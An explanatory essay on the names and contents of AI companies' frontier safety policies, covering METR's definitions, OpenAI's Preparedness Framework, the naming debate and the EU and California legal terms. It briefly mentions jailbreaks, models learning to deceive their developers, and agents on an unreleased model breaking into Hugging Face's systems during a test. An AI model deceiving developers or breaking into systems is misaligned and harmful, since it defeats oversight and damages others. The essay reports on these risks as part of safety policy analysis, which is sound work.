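# What "frontier safety policy" and "safety framework" mean, and how the terms came into use

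## What these company documents contain

"Responsible scaling policy", "frontier safety policy", "safety framework" and "frontier AI framework" are all names for a document in which an AI company sets out which dangerous abilities it will test its most capable models for, and what it will do if it finds them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Anthropic published the first of these documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Other companies use different titles. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, the coding-model developer Magic an AGI Readiness Policy, and the chipmaker Nvidia a Frontier AI Risk Assessment.

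### Two definitions

The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was still called ARC Evals in 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023, defined an RSP as a policy that specifies the level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more capable until those measures improve. "Scaling" included better tools, prompting and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) as well as bigger training runs. People soon objected to the word "responsible".

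METR wanted a good RSP to cover five things: the test results that would show it is unsafe to continue (limits), measures needed to contain the risk (protections), procedures for catching early warning signs (evaluation), readiness to pause if protections fall behind (response), and a way for outsiders to verify that the company keeps its promises (accountability).

By December 2025 METR was using a looser definition. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) defines frontier safety policies as protocols that leading AI companies adopt to keep the risks of developing and deploying state-of-the-art models "at an acceptable level". A footnote adds that there is no consensus on what level is acceptable, and no clear framework for deciding. Unlike the 2023 definition, this one does not require a stopping point. It requires only that a company aim to keep risks acceptable, and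 leaves the company to decide when it has done so. Several companies' documents meet this definition but not the 2023 one.

### From threat model to halt

A typical policy centres on a conditional promise that if a model proves able to do a certain dangerous thing, the company will have certain protections in place before it goes further. In 2023 METR hoped that this form would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, since development would stop only where tests found danger. METR acknowledged that this depended on the tests being accurate.

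The first step is a threat model, which describes a plausible way an AI system's abilities could lead to a catastrophe. METR found that the three most common threat models are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could make progress too fast for anyone to oversee. The company then uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the point at which a model would be capable enough to make that catastrophe possible. Google DeepMind, for instance, defines its "Critical Capability Levels" as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause the harm.

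The next step is evaluation, where the main danger is underestimating the model. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may appear incapable of tasks it can do, and a user who finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the refusals) or a thief who steals the model could then use those abilities. Evaluators therefore try to bring out everything the model can do, a practice known as capability elicitation. They may train away the refusals, fine-tune the model on the task, or give it web search, code execution and more computing time. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the one METR examined, called for a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. One trigger was a fourfold gain in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method, and another was six months' accumulated fine-tuning and other enhancements.

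If the model reaches the threshold, the company must apply two kinds of safeguards. Security measures protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's restrictions. Deployment measures limit what users can get from the model, through refusals, monitoring or restricted access.

The last step is a promise to hold back deployment or development if the safeguards are not ready. METR illustrated this in 2023 with a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a bioweapon. A developer that could not stop users from getting such help would have to keep the model out of use, even inside the company. If it could not protect the weights from theft, it would have to secure them as well as it could and stop developing models of that kind until its security improved. A company can make the promise about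 deployment, the one about development, or both. The case for holding back development is that a model can do harm before release if someone steals it or if it learns during training to deceive its developers.

### A worked example: biological and chemical weapons at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows these steps closely. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, appears to be the latest, though OpenAI is revising it. The framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an area of capability most closely if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement meet all five criteria.

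For biology and chemistry, OpenAI has two threat models and a threshold for each. The first concerns non-state terrorists using known agents more often and with more success. A model reaches the corresponding threshold, "High", if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares this help with what the novice could do using the tools available in 2021, so the company cannot argue that a new model adds little because last year's model already gave the same help.

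The second threat model concerns new biological agents that are as lethal and transmissible as the worst known ones and could kill millions. A model reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, once connected to laboratory tools, it can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention.

OpenAI first runs automated tests to assess a model's capabilities. The tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the initial idea through acquiring materials to release, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI tests a version of the model that refuses almost nothing, running it at the highest settings with the best available supporting software. It decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may be near a threshold. But it treats any single result as a lower bound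 on what the model might do in real use, because techniques for drawing out a model's abilities keep improving.

The scores go in a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders, which weighs all the evidence and can ask for slower and more expensive studies, such as expert probing or laboratory trials. This step therefore leaves room for judgment, although it looks like the most mechanical part of the framework.

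If the group finds that a model has reached High, OpenAI must protect the weights with security controls of a matching standard and, before releasing the model outside the company, have safeguards against misuse that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Staff list the ways the harm could occur, match each with safeguards, and report how well those safeguards work. The group can then recommend release, more testing, or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk, overseen by a board committee. For biology, the High rule on misuse safeguards applies only to external release, which is narrower than METR's 2023 illustration, where a developer without such safeguards would also have kept the model from its own staff.

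The obligation starts earlier at the Critical level, where OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, whether or not it plans to release the model. Version 2 does not specify that standard. OpenAI wrote in that version that none of its models had reached Critical and that it expected to update the framework before any did.

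As an exception, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In 2023, METR had suggested an escape clause for similar situations, with the harsher condition that a company using it should state openly that its scaling was no longer safe.

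The Critical rule has since been tested in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had yet to release. Agents running on another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. In response to both events, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models meant for release for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller-scale training continued, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The large run restarted on 28 August under new security requirements, and by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met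 the Critical threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later, after judging the safeguards sufficient, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

The threshold clearly had expensive consequences. But the halt was partial, and it is hard to separate what OpenAI did because of the threshold from what it did because of the break-in. The update that was supposed to come first was also late. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting the framework.

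### Twelve policies compared

OpenAI's framework is among the more detailed. Readers can judge how typical it is from METR's December 2025 comparison, which checked twelve companies' policies for nine elements.

| Element | Policies with it | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment safeguards | 12 | none |
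| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Accountability | 12 | none |
| Provision for updating the policy | 12 | none |

Six of the twelve documents have all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Cohere's has only four. Cohere sells AI to businesses, and its document deals largely with risks to those customers, such as insecure code and unlawful discrimination. Almost any corporate risk policy would have the elements that all twelve documents share. The threshold and the halt, which make up the conditional promise, are missing from a quarter to a third of the documents. When METR first made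 this comparison, in August 2024, it had only three policies to examine, and all three used thresholds.

Twelve is also the most recent full count of companies with a policy. METR (2025) had already listed the same twelve in March of that year, and MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025) cited a count of at least twelve from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review. METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also named six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments but had not yet published the framework these call for. The commitments are a voluntary pledge launched at the 2024 Seoul summit. METR did not count IBM, which had only summarised its existing governance practices, or Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

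There are now more documents than companies, because some companies have written a second one to address legal requirements. Anthropic announced a separate framework for California's law in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). OpenAI (2026) followed in May with a Frontier Governance Framework that covers California's law and the European Union's code of practice, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The documents also change quickly. METR's index now lists version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, so the table's Anthropic entries describe a text that the company has since rewritten.

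A tally like METR's can show that a policy addresses a subject, but not how strong the provision is. On halting development, METR counts the policies of G42, Nvidia and Google DeepMind equally, though the passages it quotes from them differ a good deal. G42 says it must pause work on a model if it cannot reach the necessary level of security. Nvidia mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" but, in the passage quoted, does not define when a pause is necessary. The Google DeepMind passage lists examples of when a model's risk is acceptable, one being that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

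xAI's entry under capability thresholds is odder still. Its criterion for biology and chemistry is that the model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions. This measures how well the refusals work, and a highly dangerous model could pass. METR itself describes its report as descriptive and attaches no endorsement to the policies in its index.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. It also calculated that a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54%, three times the median.

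## The dispute over the name "responsible scaling policy"

The dispute over METR's name for these documents began in 2023, when only Anthropic had one. Much of it took place on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The most detailed version of the objection to the name is in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a dialogue between Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research.

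### What the name takes for granted

Habryka thought the name implied three false assumptions: that the speed of scaling mainly determines whether an AI company acts responsibly, that responsible scaling is clearly possible, and that a company should keep scaling by default.

The complaint about speed depends partly on what "scaling" means. Many people take it to mean training with more computing power and data. OpenAI (2023), in a statement for that year's UK AI safety summit, called its planned document a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", because better algorithms can make a model far more capable without much increase in scale. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the same summit, defines scaling in a footnote as any broad increase in capability, whether from computing power or from algorithms. METR's definition was similarly broad. But people who hear only the name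 won't know these definitions, and even a broad definition leaves out how a company releases and guards the models it already has. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, also found the name inaccurate. He thought Anthropic had something approaching a responsible deployment policy, but that no company was close to having a responsible policy on which models it was willing to train.

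Habryka also argued that a policy on responsible scaling would have nothing to govern if responsible scaling were impossible. Simeon Campos, who criticised these policies from the standpoint of risk management, objected that the name implied the outcome of a safety test that nobody had yet run. The documents leave that outcome more open than the name does; Anthropic, for instance, promised to pause if its safety procedures fell behind. One LessWrong commenter argued more narrowly that a company that takes precautions may be more responsible than one that takes none and still not be responsible.

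The name accurately describes the default, because under METR's scheme a developer keeps scaling until its tests show danger. Anthropic presented this as an advantage, arguing that a company that wants to scale further has a direct incentive to solve the safety problems in its way. Mowshowitz quoted a critic who wanted the opposite default, in which developers stay where they are and list the circumstances that would make them scale further. Anyone who shares that view objects to the policy itself, so renaming it would not resolve the disagreement.

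Habryka also quoted a stronger criticism that James Payor had made on Twitter. Payor liked the content of the policies, but thought the name implied that there was no reason to stop and that the policy's basic concepts were not open to revision. These implications seemed deliberate to him, meant to make it harder to coordinate a halt to AI development. Payor gave no evidence about anyone's motives in the quoted remark.

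Akash Wasil feared that policymakers would think the policies were enough. In a comment on a post by Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of these policies, he wrote that the name "sounds like it came out of a propaganda department". Elsewhere, he paraphrased its message as a request from companies, under a catchy brand, to let them keep scaling and trust them to work things out over time. METR's 2023 post states that voluntary commitments will probably be insufficient and that RSPs are only a first step. However, Karnofsky conceded that early communications could have stressed the need for regulation more, and mentioned that METR had since updated the post.

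### Whether the name did any harm

The defenders mostly conceded that the name was inaccurate. Greenblatt agreed that it suggested false things and was probably a mistake, but he did not think it did much harm, though he said he might be underestimating how much names matter. He cared more about companies having a written policy on when they would stop and which safeguards they would apply at each level of capability. Critics could then argue with the policy, and employees could cite it when they objected internally. Karnofsky also leaned towards another name, though not strongly, and by the time he replied he was unsure the choice still mattered because different parties were already using different names.

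Habryka gave two reasons for caring more about the name. The first was that he judges a concept mainly by whether it brings true things to mind. The second concerned consequences, since he expected most people to come away with little more than the impression that these companies call themselves responsible. A commenter in December 2023 made a similar point about technology policy staff who cover five or more other issues, will never read the documents closely, and so learn little beyond the label.

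Nobody in these exchanges had evidence of how such readers understood the name. The British government adopted very similar wording in October 2023, which shows that the phrase spread, but not that it misled anyone. Greenblatt's view seems right for people who read the policies, but is less convincing for legislators, the audience Wasil had in mind.

### The proposed replacements

OpenAI, the British government and the critics together came up with half a dozen alternative names, which differ in how much they cover as well as in tone.

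| Name | What it would include | What it would leave out | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary safety commitments | Any safety promise a company chooses to make | Duties imposed by law | The promises are optional and may not be enough |
| Conditional pause commitments | Conditions for stopping and for resuming | Safeguards that apply without a pause | A halt is a real possibility |
| AGI scaling policy | Rules for building ever more capable AI | Any claim that the rules are adequate | The company intends to keep scaling |
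| Iterated or tiered scaling policy | Rules that tighten as models become more capable | One-off safety promises | Scaling continues in steps, which may or may not be safe |
| Preparedness framework | Assessment of severe risks and readiness for them | Any reference to scaling or stopping | Something dangerous may be coming |
| Responsible capability scaling | Risks from current systems as well as future ones | Safety practices unrelated to growing capability | Scaling continues and can be responsible |

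Campos proposed the name "voluntary safety commitments" because it does not presuppose the result of any test and conveys that the promises are neither sufficient nor a good basis for regulation. But the name is too broad to distinguish a policy with capability thresholds from the voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust that companies made in July 2023, before any RSP existed. "Voluntary" also no longer fits some of these documents, which are now subject to legal requirements.

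Habryka suggested the name "conditional pause commitments". Companies would state the conditions under which they would stop developing more powerful AI and those under which they would resume, and outsiders could criticise both. Greenblatt called this a better term and a better concept, and thought it was basically what RSPs were trying to be. But he noted that it leaves out countermeasures. Whether a company needs to pause depends on what protections it already has, and a name that also mentioned those would be too clumsy. Habryka raised another problem, which he thought RSPs shared. A company that passes the agreed benchmark has permission to continue, and he doubted that anyone could write a benchmark that would withstand the commercial pressure to pass it. The name also would not fit the policies in METR's comparison that set no conditions for halting development.

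Payor considered "AGI scaling policy" more honest. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The name drops "responsible" and makes clear what the company is building, but it keeps "scaling", so it does little to address Payor's own complaint that stopping never comes up. Mowshowitz would have accepted "AGI scaling policy", "conditional pause commitments" or plain "scaling policy". One of the two speakers in the dialogue also liked "scaling policy", because METR could then advise companies on which scaling policies were responsible. People could use the name for any such document and argue separately about whether it was good.

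In 2024, a commenter suggested "iterated scaling policy" and "tiered scaling policy" as names that would describe the mechanism without praising it. The commenter also considered "risk-informed", the adjective OpenAI had used, but worried that it might suggest, as "responsible" does, that the policies were sufficient.

OpenAI called the document it published in December 2023 a Preparedness Framework. Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the change, and a LessWrong commenter liked the name because it leads people to ask what the company is preparing for. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* adopted "preparedness framework" as the general term, even for Anthropic's policy, because "responsible scaling policy" presupposes scaling by default. The newer name avoids that assumption, but it doesn't mention halting, and a company could prepare thoroughly for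 a danger without ever promising to stop. Like "responsible scaling policy", it is also the title of one company's own document, which is a drawback in a general name.

The British government's term stayed closest to the original. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed "responsible capability scaling" first among nine practices for AI companies. Adding "capability" makes clear what is being scaled, which Anthropic had left to a footnote, but the term keeps "responsible" and "scaling", the two words the critics disliked. The British version is also broader, covering the risks of current systems, while Anthropic's policy concentrates on large-scale devastation. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023) nevertheless presented it as a new framework that several companies were already putting into practice. Anthropic welcomed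 the term and offered its RSP as an example.

### What counts as an RSP

The name was disputed partly because nobody had settled what it referred to. Habryka pointed out that METR's definition could not be literally correct, because a company can state only how much capability it believes it can handle safely, and it may be wrong. Greenblatt agreed that the definition needed the word "claim", and Mowshowitz later endorsed the correction. Under the corrected definition, an RSP is a set of claims that outsiders can dispute.

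It was also unclear whether an RSP was a forecast of what a company would do or a binding promise. Habryka expected that companies unable to retract what they had written would promise very little and leave out what their leaders really thought about the trade-offs. Greenblatt saw a benefit in making policies harder to weaken. He suggested that one document could contain both firm rules and tentative plans, as Anthropic's already did.

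The question returned in May 2024, when companies at the Seoul summit promised to publish a "safety framework". Stein-Perlman (2024), in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, summarised this on LessWrong as a promise to make responsible scaling policies. In the comments, Wasil asked people to stop using "RSP" for the whole class of documents. He argued that the public and governments should judge whether a company's scaling is responsible, and that the term was confusing because it was also the name of Anthropic's document. He preferred to call the class "voluntary safety commitments" and to refer to each company's document by its title.

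A commenter who thought this too broad listed four marks of an RSP:

- **Limits on scaling.** The commitments govern whether a company creates or enlarges a model at all, as well as whether it releases one.
- **Red lines.** The company states in advance the points beyond which even creating a model would be unsafe with its current practices, including any point beyond which it does not know how to ensure safety.
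- **Iterative updates.** Where it does not yet know what protections would be enough, it stops at an earlier, manageable point until it has published a new policy and the public has had a chance to examine it.
- **Accountable evaluations.** Outsiders can see evidence that the company will not suddenly cross a red line and is carrying out its promises faithfully, for instance through audits or protection for whistleblowers.

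The list excludes some very demanding promises. The commenter would welcome a pledge to have security that could withstand a hostile state by 2026 and to spend massively on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), but would not call it an RSP. Such a pledge leaves out when those measures would stop being enough and what the company would do if dangerous capabilities appeared before 2026.

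Another commenter called the list solid but said that no existing policy met it, though Anthropic's came closest. Anthropic's policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the safety levels for biological laboratories, and it set a red line by promising not to scale to level 4 before publishing a new policy. But the commenter did not believe Anthropic had promised to let the public examine the new policy first, and thought accountability was missing. In every existing document, the company's leaders would decide when the safeguards were good enough, with no commitment to explain their reasoning.

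Applied strictly, then, no policy met the definition. Loosening it to cover any voluntary commitment about scaling and its risks would bring back the vagueness that the list was meant to remove. The first commenter had allowed for a middle position, noting that a document could lack a few of the listed features and still seem like an RSP, or a draft of one. Most people probably used the term this way, but it gives no rule for how many features a policy can lack.

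The commenter who had written the list then argued that critics also have a reason to want a specific name. People who doubt that RSPs are useful will want to distinguish them from later voluntary policies that they might support, and they couldn't do that with a term covering every safety promise. This persuaded the other commenter, who listed what the existing documents had in common: a strong focus on testing models, an assumption that development should continue unless someone finds evidence of danger, and an assumption that company executives will decide when the safeguards are sufficient. Habryka had objected in 2023 that the name implied development should continue, whereas this commenter used that assumption to help identify the type of document, whatever it was called.

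The Federation of American Scientists avoided the choice by keeping its standards out of its definition. It used "preparedness framework" for existing policies and set out separate criteria for a robust one, acknowledging that no existing framework met all or even most of them. A weak policy can therefore still count as a preparedness framework, and the same approach would work equally well with any of the proposed names.

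In the Seoul thread, one participant said "RSP" was established enough that people should follow standard usage and debate terminology only occasionally. Another answered that the term was established only within a small circle, and that most policymakers had never heard of RSPs but knew what voluntary commitments were. The first participant was repeating a comment from December 2023, made under *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post in which Stein-Perlman had described OpenAI's new document as a responsible scaling policy "though they don't call it that". Someone had objected to that description and suggested that LessWrong rename its tag for the whole subject "Preparedness Frameworks". The reply was that "RSP" was imperfect, that OpenAI's title should not replace it as the standard term, and that usage would change more or less only if METR, or several leading AI companies together, tried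 to change it.

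## How the later names were adopted and what each covers

In 2024 METR and the leading AI companies each adopted a different name. The companies signed a pledge to publish a "safety framework", and METR began to write about "frontier AI safety policies". The industry's research body, the European Union and California have since added variants.

### "Safety framework": the Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists nine American signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) and seven from elsewhere: Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Zhipu.ai (China), Naver and Samsung Electronics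 (South Korea), and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates). According to METR, four more have since joined. Comparing its index with the original list shows that they are 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia.

In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to show how they had met the commitments by "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. AGORA, a policy archive, has a copy of the full text.

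The text defines a safety framework only by its contents. A company has to assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. It has to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. It has to describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", the company promises not to develop or deploy the model. It must also keep improving its methods and give named roles the resources to carry out the plan.

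RSPs relied on capability thresholds, but the Seoul text also lets companies define thresholds by estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model. A company could therefore write a safety framework around the probability and severity of a harm without listing any dangerous capabilities. Under the text, it should still be possible to tell whether a model has breached a threshold.

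Under the British announcement, companies were to publish frameworks "where they have not done so already", so existing documents counted. In the same announcement, OpenAI's Anna Makanju cited the Preparedness Framework as the kind of practice the commitments would spread. The pledge included the promise to halt from the start, although not every document in METR's later comparison has it.

### "Frontier AI safety policy": METR and the researchers

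In August 2024, METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind documents. The new name left out "responsible" and "scaling", the two words critics had attacked, and did not imply a position on whether development should continue. It kept "policy", although only Anthropic's document had that word in its title.

METR has never used one name consistently. The summary of the August report mostly calls the three documents "frameworks", and METR presents them as detailed versions of what the Seoul companies had promised in outline. METR's index is headed "Frontier AI Safety Policies", but lists companies that have yet to publish "a safety framework". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample text for developers, uses three names in its first paragraph. It takes the name in its title from the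 EU's code, cites METR's own report on "Frontier AI Safety Policies", and includes a disclaimer that the sample may not match METR's idea of a good "safety framework".

Researchers also use both terms. Matteo Pistillo writes of "frontier safety policies", while Alaga and co-authors write of "AI safety frameworks". Most people seem to treat "policy" and "framework" as interchangeable. In a November 2024 brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, cites METR's "Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies" in a footnote as "common elements of frontier AI safety frameworks". The Forum later listed Magic's AGI Readiness Policy as a "Framework".

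### How the Frontier Model Forum dropped "safety"

The Frontier Model Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so its usage has some influence on the companies that write these documents. At first, its wording stayed close to that of the Seoul commitments. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, its November 2024 brief, drew on those commitments and its members' own documents to list five components: identifying risks, setting thresholds, assessing models against them, mitigating the risks, and governing the process. The brief described capability thresholds as a proxy for risk and the best current practice, but allowed for thresholds based on likelihood or severity.

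The Frontier Model Forum dropped the word "safety" from the name of a report series in 2025. The first report, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), dated 22 April, called the series "Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks". By 18 June, when the Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) appeared, the series was called "Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks". But a note beside the June report's summary still describes the series as being about "frontier AI safety frameworks". The Forum also uses both names in its introduction to the series, which it dates to 22 April but said it would update.

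The Frontier Model Forum later applied the shorter name to older work. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) drops "safety" from the titles of two earlier briefs, on the components of frameworks and on thresholds, though its *Publications* page still includes the word in both titles. The report keeps "safety" in the titles of two briefs on "Frontier AI Safety Evaluations", so the Forum was not removing the word everywhere.

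The Forum does not say why it made the change, either in the annual report, in the opening sections of the June report or on the page for its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*. The text below that page's heading still mentions "safety frameworks". Meta's document was already titled "Frontier AI Framework" when the Forum made the switch, and California adopted the same phrase later that year, but neither fact explains the Forum's decision.

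The range of risks did not shrink along with the name. In November 2024 the Forum had listed two areas that a framework should cover: cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It saw no broad consensus on increasingly autonomous systems. By June 2025 it reported an emerging consensus on a third area, "advanced autonomous behavior", which includes AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend and AI that automates AI research. It also set out four features that make a risk suitable for these documents:

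- **Marginal risk.** The model adds to the danger, and is more than an equally effective substitute for existing tools such as search engines.
- **Severity and scale.** Many people could suffer severe harm, or the economic damage could reach tens of billions of dollars.
- **Credibility.** There is a believable path to the harm, even if it is unlikely.
- **Velocity and irreversibility.** The harm could happen at once or be impossible to undo.

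The June report also divides thresholds into two kinds. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the company released the model without further safeguards. Once a model crosses it, the company uses an "acceptable training or deployment threshold" to judge whether it can safely release the model or train it further with safeguards in place. The Forum calls this an "if-then" structure. Karnofsky had promoted "if-then commitments" as a name for such promises in 2024. That name describes the mechanism more exactly than the other names do, but it refers to the promise rather than the document that contains it. None of the twelve companies in METR's comparison used it as a title.

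### The two legal names

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice uses the term "Safety and Security Framework". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses "frontier AI framework". In the passages METR reproduces, the duties attached to the two terms differ from each other and from those in the Seoul pledge.

| | Seoul: safety framework | EU code: Safety and Security Framework | SB 53: frontier AI framework |
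|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have one | Companies that joined the voluntary pledge | Signatories of the code, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Large frontier developers" |
| Main contents | Thresholds for intolerable risk, safeguards, and steps to take at a threshold | Measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one the model has not reached | The company's approach to thresholds for catastrophic risk, outside assessment, internal governance and updates, among other subjects |
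| Who sees it | The public, except for sensitive details | The EU's AI Office sees the unredacted text; the public sees a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks | Anyone, on the company's website |
| How it may change | With a public update that gives reasons | With a dated changelog that explains the change | With publication of the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change |
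| Regular review | No fixed interval | At least every 12 months once the model is on the market | At least once a year |

California's SB 53 forbids all "frontier developers" to retaliate against certain whistleblowers, but requires only large ones to write a framework. As enacted, the law defines large developers as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

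The EU code specifies more of what a framework must contain. The framework's tiers must be based on what a model can do, though they may also take account of the model's tendencies or of risk estimates. A signatory must divide responsibility for systemic risks among its board or another independent body, its executives and its operational teams. Its regular review must cover whether the framework is adequate and whether the signatory has followed it. The signatory must carry out the review early if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate or has not been followed.

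SB 53 leaves more of the content to the company, which has to describe "how" it approaches each subject on the law's list. But the law demands more openness, and the developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework. In California, then, a large developer has a legal duty to follow what it has written. This partly answers the question Habryka and Greenblatt debated in 2023, whether such a document was a forecast or a binding promise. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, which Habryka had expected them to do in any text they could not retract.

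OpenAI keeps a compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside its Preparedness Framework. It is used under both legal names, as the company's frontier AI framework in California and as the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework in the EU. It also credits METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies as an influence. The title adds some confusion, since Microsoft had already used it for the document it wrote after the Seoul summit.

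For OpenAI, the legal names came with a wider scope. Its compliance document covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework sets for severe harm. It also covers harmful manipulation, though OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory. But for biological and chemical weapons, the compliance document's two upper tiers repeat the Preparedness Framework's definitions of High and Critical almost word for word.

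The compliance document's procedures, however, apply to models that OpenAI has released. They cover internally used models only in some cases that involve evading oversight. Someone who read only that document would find more kinds of harm than in the Preparedness Framework, but could miss OpenAI's strictest promise, the Framework's rule on halting development at the Critical level.

Having two documents also makes it harder for outsiders to judge compliance. METR warns that a gap between a company's published safety policy and a legal requirement does not prove a breach. The company may have a separate compliance document, or the requirement may not apply to it or may not yet be in force.

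California also hasn't settled how much detail it expects. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that the state is just beginning to implement SB 53. They describe the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving government bodies the power to check. They list several choices still to be made, including which companies such rules should cover and how detailed a frontier AI framework should be. California has inspired similar measures in New York and Illinois, they write, so its choices may affect what the term means elsewhere.

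### Which documents the names admit

Most companies use "framework" in their titles. Of the twelve titles that METR listed in December 2025, nine contain that word, two contain "policy" (Anthropic's and Magic's) and only four contain "safety" (those of Google DeepMind, Naver, G42 and Amazon). Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment contains none of the three. Whatever its reason, the Forum moved closer to most companies' titles when it dropped "safety" from the general name.

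But titles are a poor guide to the contents, as four borderline documents show.

| Document | Seoul "safety framework" | METR's "frontier AI safety policy" | The Forum's "frontier AI framework" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere's Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Doubtful: it has no capability thresholds and deals largely with risks to business customers | METR includes it | The Forum lists it, but many of its risks lack the four features |
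| Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Doubtful: it covers severe risks but has no capability thresholds | METR includes it | The Forum lists it, and some of its risks have the four features |
| IBM's account of its AI governance | No, in METR's judgment | METR leaves it out | Not on the Forum's April 2025 list |
| Samsung's on-device AI Safety Framework | In title, but probably not for frontier AI | METR leaves it out | Not on the Forum's April 2025 list |

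Cohere's document is the hardest to classify. Besides insecure code and discrimination, it addresses malware and child sexual exploitation. These can be serious harms, but insecure code written for a business customer is very different from the sudden, large-scale catastrophes the Forum is concerned with. The document easily fits METR's loose 2025 definition. The Forum also lists it, although the Forum's own later criteria would exclude much of its content.

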